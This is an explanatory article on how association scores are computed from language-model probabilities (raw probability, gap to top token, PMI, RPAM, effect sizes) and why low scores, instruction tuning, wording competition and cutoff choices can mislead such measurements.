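# Measuring what language models associate through zero-shot probabilities, and what such measures miss

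## What a zero-shot association score measures

A language model calculates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and in the process it acquires associations, so that some words, facts or traits make others more likely. English speakers often write "bread and butter", so a model given "bread and" will usually assign "butter" a much higher probability than "ladder". Researchers measure such associations to look for stereotypes, for instance, or to find out which facts a model has learned. The most common method is to put the first item into a short prompt and see what probability the model gives the second. A high probability is fairly easy to interpret, but a low one is harder because the model may have learned a connection that this particular prompt did not elicit.

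### From a word pair to a number

A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ansari (2026) points out in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* that in most tokenisers, "17" with and without a space in front are different tokens with very different probabilities. The same is true of "butter". In each layer, the model computes an internal state (a long list of numbers) for every token position. It then turns the last layer's state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one, so an increase in the probability of "butter" lowers the combined probability of the other tokens.

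During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of its training text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts it to give the actual next token a higher probability. A model with only this training is a base model. Developers usually then turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it on requests paired with good answers, and often also by rewarding it for answers that people prefer.

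A researcher scores a pair using a template, a fixed wording with a slot for the first item. For their association score, *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) use the template "These words are associated: bread and", where "bread" fills the slot, and look at what the model predicts next. The procedure is zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contains no worked examples and the model gets no extra training for the task. *RPAM* compares "butter" only with the other words on a list, the candidate set, so the score depends partly on what else is on the list. Other scores divide the probability of "butter" after the full prompt by its probability after a baseline prompt that leaves out "bread". They do this because "butter" is a more common word than "ghee" and would be more probable after almost any prompt. The logarithm of that ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI).

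### Text, learned dependence and probability

The probability a model gives "butter" after one template is a single observation of the model's output. People often use it as if it established whether the model has learned a dependence that makes "butter" more likely given "bread", and sometimes as if it measured how often the two words occur together in the training text.

Two items can be dependent even if the text never links them explicitly. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) gives the example of a woman who, according to the training text, grew up in France, attended French schools and wrote books in French. The text never mentions her native language, but a model should still favour French. Counting how often her name appears next to "native speaker" would miss this dependence.

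Word frequency can also affect a zero-shot result without any link between two particular words. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different bodies of text, keeping the training recipe fixed. They then measured how closely the word frequencies in each body of text matched those in a test, ignoring word order and word pairs. For models of 3.36 billion parameters, this measure ranked three training sets in the same order as the models' zero-shot accuracy on all eight tests compared. Nearly all the test vocabulary occurred in every training set, but at different frequencies. The training sets also differed in genre and curation, so that comparison alone shows only a correlation, but the pattern held when Kim and colleagues selected documents from within a single source. They studied test accuracy, not association scores,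 but both are computed from the same probabilities, so word frequency probably affects association scores too.

Hodel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true strength of the associations in a model, so they check their score against human ratings and against text the model generates.

### What the probabilities mean before and after instruction tuning

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. What probability should a good model give to "heads"? Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, show that the question has three defensible answers:

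- If the model's job is to continue text as people write it, the right value is the share of writers who put "heads" at that point, including any habit of writing "heads" more than "tails". Wagner and Abend call this the completion distribution.
- If the job is to report how the world behaves, the right value is 0.7, which belongs to the event distribution.
- If the job is to guess the outcome correctly as often as possible, the right value is 1, because a guesser who always names the likelier side makes the fewest mistakes. This is the response distribution.

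Pretraining trains a model to match the completion distribution, since the penalty for wrong predictions is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. Instruction tuning on example answers uses the same kind of penalty, but the frequencies come from people or systems that were trying to give a good answer. Training on human preferences moves further from matching frequencies, because reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best-scoring answer. In practice, developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model.

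The form of the prompt also matters. Given "The keys to the cabinet", an ideal base model should give "are" a probability roughly equal to how often it follows those words in ordinary text. If the prompt instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next, an ideal model answering the question should give "are" a probability close to 1. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two kinds of prompt, assuming the probabilities should agree. Wagner and Abend object that a gap is expected and does not show a defect in the model.

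This is a problem for measuring associations. If writers follow "bread and" with "butter" 60% of the time and "jam" 10% of the time, a perfect base model reproduces those proportions. But a perfect answerer, when asked which word goes best with "bread", puts almost all the probability on "butter". The probability of "jam" falls close to zero, even though the model hasn't unlearned anything about jam.

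The completion distribution reflects what the model learned from text, which can differ from how the world is. Wagner and Abend cite a finding by Paik and colleagues (2021) that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. A high score for "green" is a correct measurement of what text has taught the model, but it is not the model's best estimate of the colour of bananas.

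Wagner and Abend's argument concerns ideal models, but measurements on real models are consistent with it. Ansari asked 15 base models and their instruction-tuned versions for a random whole number in a range, and calculated the probability each model gave to every number in that range. For all 15, the probabilities were less even after tuning. For Gemma 3 4B and the numbers 1 to 30, the distance from an even spread (0 is perfectly even, and the maximum is just under 1) rose from 0.135 to 0.966. When the start of the answer was fixed as "Answer:", the tuned version gave 17 a probability of 1.000.

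Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured how far OLMo 2's answers strayed from the proportions requested in the prompt at successive stages of its training. The error was 0.236 after pretraining, then rose to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 over the later stages. Further pretraining-style training on code did not raise the error in Qwen2.5, which was 0.168 for the code-trained version, 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version. Base models still only approximate the completion distribution, and all three that the paper compared with tuned versions failed on both of the harder five-way targets.

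These results go somewhat beyond Wagner and Abend's account. A rational guesser concentrates probability on one answer when that answer is more likely to be right. The tuned models concentrate probability even when asked for a random number, where no answer is more correct than another. A near-zero probability in such a model is therefore weak evidence about what it has learned, even when the prompt gives it no reason to favor one answer.

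### Four reasons for a low score

A low score often means that there is no association. Most pairs of words have little to do with each other, which is enough to explain a low probability for "ladder" after "bread and". Concluding that there is no association requires a cutoff, and scores are least certain at the low end of the scale. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) compared models' probabilities with the words that people supplied for the same sentences and found less agreement for improbable words, possibly in part because too few people had supplied them.

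An answer can also score low because the probability went to another wording. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option on the list is "whirlpool bath", but a model is more likely to produce "bathtub", which is not on the list and takes probability away from "whirlpool bath". In another example, about the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 correctly scores "USA" above "Canada", but scores "Canada" higher when the correct option is written as "U.S. of A."

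Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) show in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that this loss has a limit. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains for all unlisted answers. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45, still below "whirlpool bath". The same limit applies to association scores. If "butter" gets 0.02 and the listed candidates together get 0.90, unlisted wordings of "butter" can add at most 0.10. The limit is useless when the candidates together get almost no probability. Ansari found an extreme case in Qwen3-0.6B, which by default begins its reply with a marker that opens a block of reasoning. That marker got 0.99965 of the probability, and all the valid numbers together got about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Closing the reasoning block in the prompt before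 scoring fixed the problem.

The template itself may fail to elicit the association. Hodel and colleagues scored word pairs in GPT-2 and compared the results with human ratings of how similar the words are. The correlation was 0.57 with the template for single words and 0.74 with a template they had designed for longer phrases, which puts the first item into a short quoted sentence. They had tuned both templates on GPT-2 using human associations as the guide, so 0.74 probably overstates how well the method works, but the difference is large enough that it could overturn a conclusion drawn from one wording.

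Finally, later training may have suppressed the output. In Ansari's random-number experiment, base models gave the multiples of ten inside the range 0.92 to 1.12 times their fair share of the probability, while tuned models gave them 0.00 to 0.12 times. It would be wrong to conclude from this drop that the tuned models had lost the fact that 50 lies between 1 and 100.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) similarly reports that cultural differences between countries could be read from the early layers of seven models but no longer from the late ones. All seven had been through some tuning, so the comparison cannot show how their base models would have behaved.

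Tuning does not always have this effect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that tuning made models worse on average at telling human-written from AI-written German texts, but corrected the answers of several base models that had judged negated statements badly. The obvious check for suppression is to compare a tuned model with its base model, using the same prompt.

### What proves a missed association

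Several other elicitation methods can draw out what a model has learned:

- Direct questioning asks the model for the association outright, as *PromptNCE* (2026) does by requesting an estimate of how often people would give a certain word as their first response.
- Few-shot prompting puts a handful of solved examples in front of the question.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from the model's hidden states, its internal states during processing.
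- Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small, chosen dataset, after which researchers test what it has become able to do.

If one of these methods finds a link between "bread" and "butter" where the zero-shot score found none, the score may have missed an association. Alternatively, the other method may use too loose a standard for what counts as a link, or it may have created the link itself.

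To rule this out, the researcher has to apply both methods to the same pair in the same model, because a link in an instruction-tuned model may not exist in its base model. The test items must stay out of any training that the second method involves, because a classifier trained on "bread" labelled "butter" can repeat that label. The second method must also find no link between unrelated control pairs such as "bread" and "ladder". If it rates those just as highly, its result for "butter" is not evidence of a link. The researcher also has to show that the method did not teach the model the link, which is hardest with fine-tuning because it trains the model further.

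Mehri and Schütze's design handles that last difficulty well. They take a relation the model learned in pretraining, such as the one between places and continents, and swap each continent for a random animal, so that Europe becomes "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tune the model on some of the places, telling it, for example, that the emblem of Italy in a certain novel shows the crab, and never mention continents or the rule. Then they ask about a place they held back, such as Munich. If the model answers "crab" more often than chance, it must already have grouped Munich with the other European places, because the fine-tuning examples do not include Munich and the pretraining text does not connect it with crabs.

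Mehri and Schütze also redraw the random labels to rule out a lucky pairing of continent and animal, and they control for how often the places occur in pretraining text and how well the model recalled the original relation. But Munich resembles Paris in many ways besides its continent, so the design shows that the model groups such places together without showing that the word "Europe" connects them.

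Probes leave the model unchanged, but a probe's classifier can learn the task from its training examples. Laubrock therefore tested his probes on whole groups of related texts that they had not seen, and repeated the procedure with shuffled labels to see how well a probe could do when there was no real pattern to find. He also trained classifiers on word counts alone, without a language model, and they too separated human from AI-written texts well. So the words of the prompt already contained the information, and a successful probe shows that the model retained it. That would not be enough to show that a model associates "bread" with "butter". The prompt contains only "bread", and a probe could detect that word after learning from its own training examples that "butter" goes with it. Its results would look the same as those of a probe that had found the association in the model.

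## How the scores are calculated

Association scores differ in what they compare a continuation's probability with, so two scores can rank the same two words in opposite orders. In the formulas, $x$ is the prompt containing the first item, $v$ is the second item, and $P(v \mid x)$ is the probability of $v$ after $x$. Logarithms are base 2 unless stated otherwise, so a difference of one bit means a factor of two.

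### Raw probability and the problem of length

The simplest score is $P(v \mid x)$ itself. If $v$ is a single token, a researcher can read it straight from the model's output. Longer items take an extra step. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, scored gender terms after prompts such as "The person who has testosterone is". A tokeniser may cut "nonbinary" into "non", "bi" and "nary". The probability of the whole word is then the probability of "non" after the prompt, times the probability of "bi" once "non" is there, times the probability of "nary" after both. In practice researchers add logarithms, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately:

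$$\log P(v \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(v_j \mid x, v_1, \ldots, v_{j-1})$$

Here $v_1$ to $v_n$ are the tokens of $v$.

This uncorrected sum mixes the association with everything else that makes a phrase likely or unlikely, including its length, since each further token can only lower the total. In a simple example from *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), the option "moves" is one token and "stays still" is three, so the difference in length alone biases the sum towards "moves".

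A common remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens, $n$, which gives the mean log-probability per token. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) scores multiple-choice answers this way. But *Consistency Without Alignment* rejects the mean on the grounds that it replaces a bias towards short options with a bias towards predictable ones. Suppose, for example, that the three pieces of "nonbinary" have probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.95, because the last two are almost certain once the first has appeared. The whole word has a probability of about 0.00086. A rival word of one token with a probability of 0.01 is nearly 12 times as likely. Yet "nonbinary" scores higher on the mean, with −3.4 bits against −6.6 for the rival, because the two predictable pieces raise its average even though they are not evidence of a link with the prompt.

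Dividing by the number of characters instead avoids depending on how a particular tokeniser splits the word. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared this method with the plain sum and with PMI on benchmark tests for base models. Character normalisation did best in three of their four languages, though it won only 55% of pairwise comparisons among the smaller models.

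Holtzman and colleagues suggest that dividing by length may help because it crudely corrects for how common a phrase is. Tokenisers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent, so a phrase of many tokens is usually rare. If that is right, length normalisation makes roughly the same correction that PMI makes explicitly, but by dividing rather than subtracting.

### The gap to the most likely token

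A probability of 0.02 can be impressive or negligible depending on the prompt. After an open-ended prompt, hundreds of words may be reasonable and none of them very probable. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, a study of how models learn facts about categories such as "airplanes are fast", therefore compare the target with whatever token the model ranks first:

$$G(x, v) = \log P(v \mid x) - \log \max_{u} P(u \mid x)$$

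The maximum runs over the whole vocabulary. $G$ is zero if the target is the most likely token, and negative otherwise. If "fast" has a probability of 0.02 and the top token has 0.04, the gap is −1 bit. If the top token has 0.9, the gap is −5.5 bits, although "fast" is as probable as before. For targets of several tokens, Mun and colleagues average over the tokens, which brings back the bias towards predictable endings.

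The gap corrects for how spread out the model's probabilities are, but it makes the score depend on the top token, which may have nothing to do with the association. After "Airplanes are", the top token could easily be a function word such as "a" or "not". The gap also doesn't correct for word frequency. Instruction tuning often concentrates probability on one answer, so a target's gap can widen after tuning even if its own probability doesn't change.

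*How Language Models Compress and Compare* uses a different gap, the one between the two highest-scoring options on a list. This gap shows how clearly the model favors one listed answer over the others, but it can be wide even when the model would almost never produce any of them.

### Surface form competition

"Whirlpool bath" loses probability to "bathtub" because different ways of writing the same thing compete for probability. Holtzman and colleagues named this surface form competition, where a surface form is one particular way of writing something. "Computer" and "PC" compete in the same way, so each looks more weakly associated with, say, programming than the concept they share.

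Suppose that after a prompt about writing a program, a model gives "computer" a probability of 0.50, "PC" 0.06 and "tablet" 0.09. (These numbers are invented.) If a researcher scores only "PC" and "tablet", raw probability favours "tablet", even though the two names for a computer have 0.56 between them. Wiegreffe and colleagues turned the idea into a quantity. For each listed option, they take the total probability of all its wordings and subtract the probability of the wording on the list, and then they add up these differences:

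$$\text{SFC}(C, x) = \sum_{c \in C} \bigl( P(G_c \mid x) - P(c \mid x) \bigr)$$

$C$ is the list, and $G_c$ is the set of all strings that mean the same as $c$, including $c$ itself. For "PC" in the example, the difference is 0.50. Scoring $P(G_c \mid x)$ directly would solve this problem, but it requires a complete list of synonyms, which researchers rarely have.

A score divided by length is still the score of one string, so it still depends on the wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) isolates this effect by training models on equivalent knowledge in different wordings or languages. If these models get different scores, the difference comes from the measurement, not from the knowledge they were taught.

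Holtzman and colleagues removed the competition between wordings of the same answer for one type of question. In COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the model might have to complete "The bar closed because". GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the second wording was about 55 times less likely, though it is just as good an answer. Holtzman and colleagues then reversed the sentence, giving the model "It was 3 AM so" or "It was 3:30AM so" and scoring "the bar closed" as the continuation. Its log-probability was about −12 both times. Because the scored string was the same for both prompts, no other wording of the answer could take probability away from it.

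They conclude that competition is the main reason raw probability does worse than PMI on COPA. The single example is convincing, but the accuracy figures are less so. If competition were the main reason, raw probability should have done clearly better on the reversed questions. Its accuracy rose in four of the eight models, stayed level in one and fell in three, including the two largest. But reversing a sentence can make it less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

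### PMI against a baseline prompt

Written out, with $b$ as the baseline prompt, PMI is

$$\text{PMI}(x, v) = \log \frac{P(v \mid x)}{P(v \mid b)}$$

A value of zero means the first item made no difference, a positive value means it made $v$ more likely, and a negative value means it made $v$ less likely. PMI describes one specific pair. Averaging it over all pairs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives mutual information. *PromptNCE* explains that mutual information measures how much we can learn about one variable from another in general.

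In the textbook definition, the denominator is the probability of $v$ with no context at all. Holtzman and colleagues tried this and found that the estimates "vary wildly", because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not trained to predict a fragment of a document without any preceding text, and many of the answers were very rare phrases. So they replaced the empty context with a short piece of text that sets up the same kind of answer, usually the end of the original prompt. They call the result domain-conditional PMI.

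In the bar example, the researcher divides the probability of "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because" by its probability after "because" alone, then does the same for "it was crowded". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" the higher raw probability, but "it was 3 AM" had the higher ratio. This is because "it was crowded" is fairly likely after "because" whatever the sentence is about, while "it was 3 AM" becomes much more likely when the sentence is about a bar closing.

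The same division can also cancel surface form competition, under a condition that is easy to overlook. The probability of "PC" is the probability of the concept, $G$, multiplied by the share of that probability that goes to the wording "PC". Writing the share as $r$,

$$\frac{P(v \mid x)}{P(v \mid b)} = \frac{P(G \mid x)}{P(G \mid b)} \times \frac{r(v \mid x)}{r(v \mid b)}$$

If the model divides the concept's probability among its words in the same way after both prompts, the last fraction is 1 and the choice of word doesn't affect the score. In the invented example, let the baseline probabilities be 0.05 for "computer", 0.006 for "PC" and 0.03 for "tablet". The ratios are then 10, 10 and 3, so "PC" now scores the same as "computer" and higher than "tablet". But suppose the baseline prompt were informal and gave "PC" 0.03 and "computer" 0.026. The concept's total would still be 0.056, but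 the ratio for "PC" would fall to 2, below "tablet", so a difference in tone between the prompts would look like a weak association.

Even when the shares cancel, PMI gives the relative increase in the concept's probability, not its total probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that there is no general reason for the two to pick the same answer. They also describe a new kind of competition that PMI introduces, in which an answer that suits many questions has a high baseline probability and so gets a lower PMI for each of them. A word with many associates can therefore look weakly associated with all of them.

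PMI is also sensitive to errors in very small baseline probabilities. If the true baseline is 0.000002 and the model's estimate is 0.000001, the PMI rises by one bit, even though the two probabilities differ by only 0.000001.

The correction improves accuracy on some multiple-choice tests but not others. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% with raw probability to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the natural ending to a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while the length-normalised score reached 77.2%. Many of the wrong endings in HellaSwag are on topic but strange in themselves, so an ending's plausibility on its own is a useful clue, and PMI removes it. Researchers measuring an association usually want to remove the effect of that plausibility, so OpenBookQA is the better guide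 for them.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt didn't list the possible answers. When the prompt did list them, PMI usually lowered the accuracy of their two strongest models, both of them instruction-tuned. Association templates don't normally list the candidates, so they are closer to the first case. Qian and colleagues' results are less favourable to PMI. One of their criteria was how well scores separated a trained model from chance. By that criterion, PMI did better in 66% of its comparisons among models of 2 billion parameters, but in only 17% among three larger models. Another criterion was whether scores rose steadily during training, and PMI did better in only 18% of those comparisons among the smaller models.

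### Renormalised probability and RPAM

Renormalising means dividing each candidate's probability by the total for the candidate set, so that the shares add up to one. The Relative Probability Association Metric (RPAM) is a score of this kind, although Hodel and colleagues define it differently.

Just before a language model produces probabilities, it has a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and don't add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. With $z_v$ as the logit of $v$ and $V$ as the vocabulary,

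$$P(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}}$$

RPAM applies the same function, but its sum covers only the candidate set $C$:

$$\text{RPAM}(v, x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by the full-vocabulary sum leaves its value unchanged and turns every term into an ordinary probability:

$$\text{RPAM}(v, x) = \frac{P(v \mid x)}{\sum_{c \in C} P(c \mid x)}$$

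For words of one token, RPAM is exactly the renormalised probability. The full-vocabulary sum cancels out, so the score doesn't reflect how likely the candidates are as a group. Two candidates with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 get scores of 0.8 and 0.2, but so do two with probabilities of 0.000004 and 0.000001, which the model would almost never produce.

The identity doesn't hold for words with more than one token. For these, Hodel and colleagues multiply the relative score of the first token by the average probability of the remaining tokens, which they calculate over the whole vocabulary. The scores on a list no longer have to add up to one, and the average brings back some of the problem with predictable word endings. The effect should be small in their tests, since only about 5% of the words in their main set of stereotype tests have more than one token in GPT-2.

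RPAM also depends on word order. The probability of "butter" after "bread" can differ from that of "bread" after "butter", but people usually give a pair a single rating for how related the words are. To compare RPAM with such ratings, Hodel and colleagues scored each pair in both orders and took the mean.

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much probability the answer options get in total on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. With neither the options nor the question in the prompt, the options got about 0% of the probability on average. Listing them raised this to 67%. Adding the question raised the total by only about 3 more percentage points but raised accuracy by about 12, so the question mostly moved probability from one option to another. RPAM's templates don't list the candidates, so the candidates' combined probability may well be low, although common single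 words should get more probability than exam answers. Anyone who calculates RPAM already has the logits needed to calculate this total, and reporting it next to the score would show whether the score compares likely words or a few very unlikely ones.

Renormalising can still improve the scores. Hodel and colleagues used GPT-2 to score how pleasant words are, and with one of their templates the correlation with human ratings was 0.85 with renormalisation and 0.02 without it. This is probably because some cue words make the whole list more likely than others do, perhaps because they fit the template better. Dividing by the total removes this variation, which is unrelated to pleasantness.

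Qian and colleagues reached a different conclusion for benchmarks. They compared the plain probability of the correct answer with accuracy and, in Norwegian only, with its renormalised probability. Plain probability did better in 93% of the comparisons among their small models and 63% among the larger ones. But they wanted a score that tracks a model's progress during training, and a rise in the total probability of sensible answers is part of that progress. When only the cue changes and the model stays the same, a change in that total is more likely to be a nuisance. They also warn that their criteria identify informative scores, which may not be the most valid ones.

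### Differences between groups of targets

Studies of stereotypes usually compare groups of words. One of the tests that Hodel and colleagues use has male names and female names as targets, and words about careers and words about family as attributes. For each name $t$, they take the mean RPAM score of the career words, $A$, and subtract the mean score of the family words, $B$:

$$s(t) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\, \text{RPAM}(a, t) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\, \text{RPAM}(b, t)$$

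A positive value means that the name favours career words. They then compare the average for the male names, $X$, with the average for the female names, $Y$, and divide by the standard deviation of $s$ over all the names together:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{t \in X}\, s(t) - \text{mean}_{t \in Y}\, s(t)}{\text{std}_{t \in X \cup Y}\, s(t)}$$

The result is an effect size, which measures the difference between the groups relative to the variation among individual names. By a convention of the statistician Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Cohen's measure divides by the variation within each group, but this formula also counts the difference between the groups as variation, so $d$ can't exceed 2 when the groups are of equal size. The two measures differ little for effects up to 0.8, which becomes about 0.74 under this formula.

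Comparing groups removes anything that affects all the names equally. If "office" is more probable than "cousins" after both "John" and "Amy" because it is a more common word, that difference cancels out. For the same reason, $d$ is zero whenever a model associates careers equally strongly with both groups, however strong that association is.

Dividing by the standard deviation discards the absolute size of the difference. In an invented test with two names in each group, $s$ might be 0.0012 and 0.0010 for the male names and 0.0008 and 0.0006 for the female names. The effect size $d$ is then about 1.8, which counts as very large, and it would be the same if every value were a hundred times bigger. A large $d$ can therefore come from differences too small to visibly affect the text the model writes.

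### One invented example, scored several ways

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model associates violins with rosin, the resin that players rub on their bows. The researcher uses RPAM's template for single words, "These words are associated: violin and", and compares the probabilities of "rosin" and "piano" as the next word. In this invented example, "rosin" has a probability of 0.0004 and "piano" has 0.01, while the most likely token has 0.16. As a baseline, the researcher replaces "violin" with "instrument", and the probabilities become 0.00002 for "rosin" and 0.012 for "piano".

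| Score | rosin | piano | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.0004 | 0.01 | piano |
| Gap to the most likely token | −8.6 bits | −4.0 bits | piano |
| Share of the two-word candidate set | 3.8% | 96.2% | piano |
| PMI, baseline "instrument" | 4.3 bits | −0.26 bits | rosin |

"Rosin" is 20 times as likely after "violin" as after "instrument", while "piano" is 0.83 times as likely. The PMI captures the large effect of "violin" on "rosin", but the raw probability, the gap and the share do not, because "rosin" is such a rare word. Someone who looked only at those three scores might decide that the model had not linked violins with rosin.

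But PMI can also mislead. Its value for "piano" is slightly negative, which a researcher could read as evidence that the model doesn't associate violins with pianos. The value is low because the baseline word, "instrument", already makes "piano" about as likely as "violin" does. Suppose the researcher uses "something" as the baseline word instead, and "rosin" then has a baseline probability of 0.00001 and "piano" 0.0002. The ratios become 40 for "rosin" and 50 for "piano", or 5.3 and 5.6 bits. Both words now show a strong association with "violin", and the one for "piano" is slightly stronger.

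Both baselines are reasonable. PMI with the "instrument" baseline measures what the model associates with violins as opposed to instruments in general, while PMI with the "something" baseline also includes what it associates with violins because they are instruments. A PMI near zero is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline prompt. Averaging over several baselines would make the result depend less on any one of them, but it would blend these two measurements into one number.

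The candidate set affects a renormalised score just as much. If the researcher replaces "piano" with "ladder", and "ladder" has a probability of 0.00001 after "violin", the share for "rosin" rises from 3.8% to 97.6%, even though the model, the prompt and the probability of "rosin" haven't changed.

The list of candidates can reverse a comparison between two cues. Suppose the candidates are "rosin" and "bow". After "violin", "rosin" has a probability of 0.0004 and "bow" has 0.0396, so the relative score for "rosin", its share of the candidates' total probability, is 1%. After "drum", "rosin" has 0.00002 and "bow" has 0.00018, so the relative score for "rosin" is 10%. "Rosin" is 20 times as likely after "violin" as after "drum", but its relative score is a tenth as high, because "violin" raises the probability of "bow" even more. Anyone who used this list would conclude that the model links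 rosin more closely with drums than with violins.

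## Cutoffs and statistical assumptions

Suppose a model gives "rosin" a probability of 0.0004 after "violin" and 0.00002 after "instrument". A researcher who requires a probability of at least 0.001 would conclude that the model doesn't associate violins with rosin, but one who requires a tenfold increase over the "instrument" baseline would conclude that it does. Every such cutoff counts some pairs as associated that the model hasn't linked (false positives) and misses some that it has (false negatives).

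### Cutoffs for a single pair

A fixed probability cutoff treats common and rare words unequally. *PromptNCE* gives a model rough guidance for estimating how often people say a word first, averaged over all possible cues: 0.001 to 0.01 for very common responses such as "water", 0.00001 to 0.0001 for most words, and as little as 0.000001 for rare ones. These rates are not measurements, but if a model's probabilities had similar base rates, "water" could pass a cutoff of 0.001 after almost any cue, producing false positives. A word with a base rate of 0.00001 would reach the cutoff only if a cue made it 100 times as likely, so even a strong association could be a false negative.

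Ranking the candidates avoids having to choose a numerical cutoff. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge, measures whether a model can score every correct answer to a question above every plausible incorrect one, however the question is worded. For the location of the Empire State Building, both "NYC" and "New York City" should score higher than other cities. This works because the question has definite wrong answers. But "violin" goes with "bow", "string" and "orchestra" as well as "rosin", and only one of them can rank first. A rule that accepts only the top word gives false negatives for the rest. It also gives a false positive when no candidate is related to the cue, because some word has to rank first. If ten unrelated words are equally likely to rank first, each does so 10% of the time.

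A third rule requires the first item to multiply the probability of the second by some minimum factor. *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (2023) builds a score from two such factors. Take the fact that Shakespeare's occupation was playwright. The first factor is how many times likelier "playwright", in any wording, becomes when the prompt specifies the relation (occupation) instead of some other relation, as in "Shakespeare married a". The second is how many times likelier it becomes when the prompt specifies Shakespeare. The score is the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). If specifying the relation makes "playwright" 100 times as likely and specifying Shakespeare makes no difference, the score is still 10. A cutoff of 5 would then credit the model with a fact about Shakespeare when it had only learned that "playwright" is an occupation.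 The second factor alone is a better measure of an association with Shakespeare.

Cutoffs based on multiples also fail at both ends of the probability scale. A word with a baseline probability of 0.2 can become at most five times as likely, so it can never meet a tenfold cutoff. A word that goes from 0.0000001 to 0.000001 does meet it, although a trivial change in the prompt's wording might cause the same increase.

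The fourth option is to score many unrelated control pairs with the same template and set the cutoff at a high percentile of their scores. At the 95th percentile, about 5% of unrelated pairs will pass. The other rules don't fix this rate in advance, but 5% can still be too many. If a researcher tests 10,000 pairs and the model associates only 100 of them, about 495 unrelated pairs will pass, far more than the real associations. The 99.9th percentile would cut this to about 10, but estimating it reliably takes many thousands of controls, because only one control score in a thousand lies above it.

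The controls must also resemble the tested pairs in word frequency and length. If the control words are rarer, the cutoff will be too low for common words and produce false positives. If some of the supposedly unrelated pairs are related, the cutoff will be too high and produce false negatives. The researcher also has to score pairs that the model has certainly learned, because even well-chosen controls can't show how many real associations fall below the cutoff.

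### Effect sizes for groups of words

For comparisons between groups, such as male and female names, researchers often judge the effect size $d$ by Cohen's labels of small, medium and large. Hodel and colleagues use a looser rule and count any positive $d$ as a detection. All ten of their tests were positive in each of their three main models. If a model did not distinguish between two groups, $d$ would still be positive about half the time, so ten independent tests would all be positive with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The tests aren't quite independent, since five of them share the same lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, but the combined result is still much stronger evidence than any single positive value.

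All ten tests concern associations that earlier research had found in people. None compares two groups for which the right answer is "no difference", so a score that always came out positive would also detect all ten associations. The perfect detection rate therefore doesn't show how often the method produces false positives.

An effect size can reach Cohen's cutoffs by chance. The test on careers and family has eight names in each group. If all 16 scores came from the same normal distribution, $d$ would reach 0.2 (small) in the expected direction about 36% of the time, 0.5 (medium) about 17% of the time and 0.8 (large) about 6% of the time. A permutation test checks for this without assuming a normal distribution. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the 16 names into two groups of eight and recalculates $d$ to see how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the observed one.

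The limit of 2 on $d$ follows from its denominator. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two group means and $W$ the average variance within the groups. When the groups are of equal size, each group's mean lies $\Delta/2$ from the overall mean, so the variance of all the scores together is $W + \Delta^2/4$. Then

$$d = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{W + \Delta^2/4}} \le \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\Delta^2/4}} = 2$$

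for any positive $\Delta$. The value reaches 2 only if every name in a group has the same score.

Hodel and colleagues took this formula from the word embedding association test (WEAT), which compares embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that represent words) instead of probabilities. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) defines WEAT with the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the population standard deviation because it divides by one less than the number of names. With this version and eight names in each group, the formula's maximum is about 1.94.

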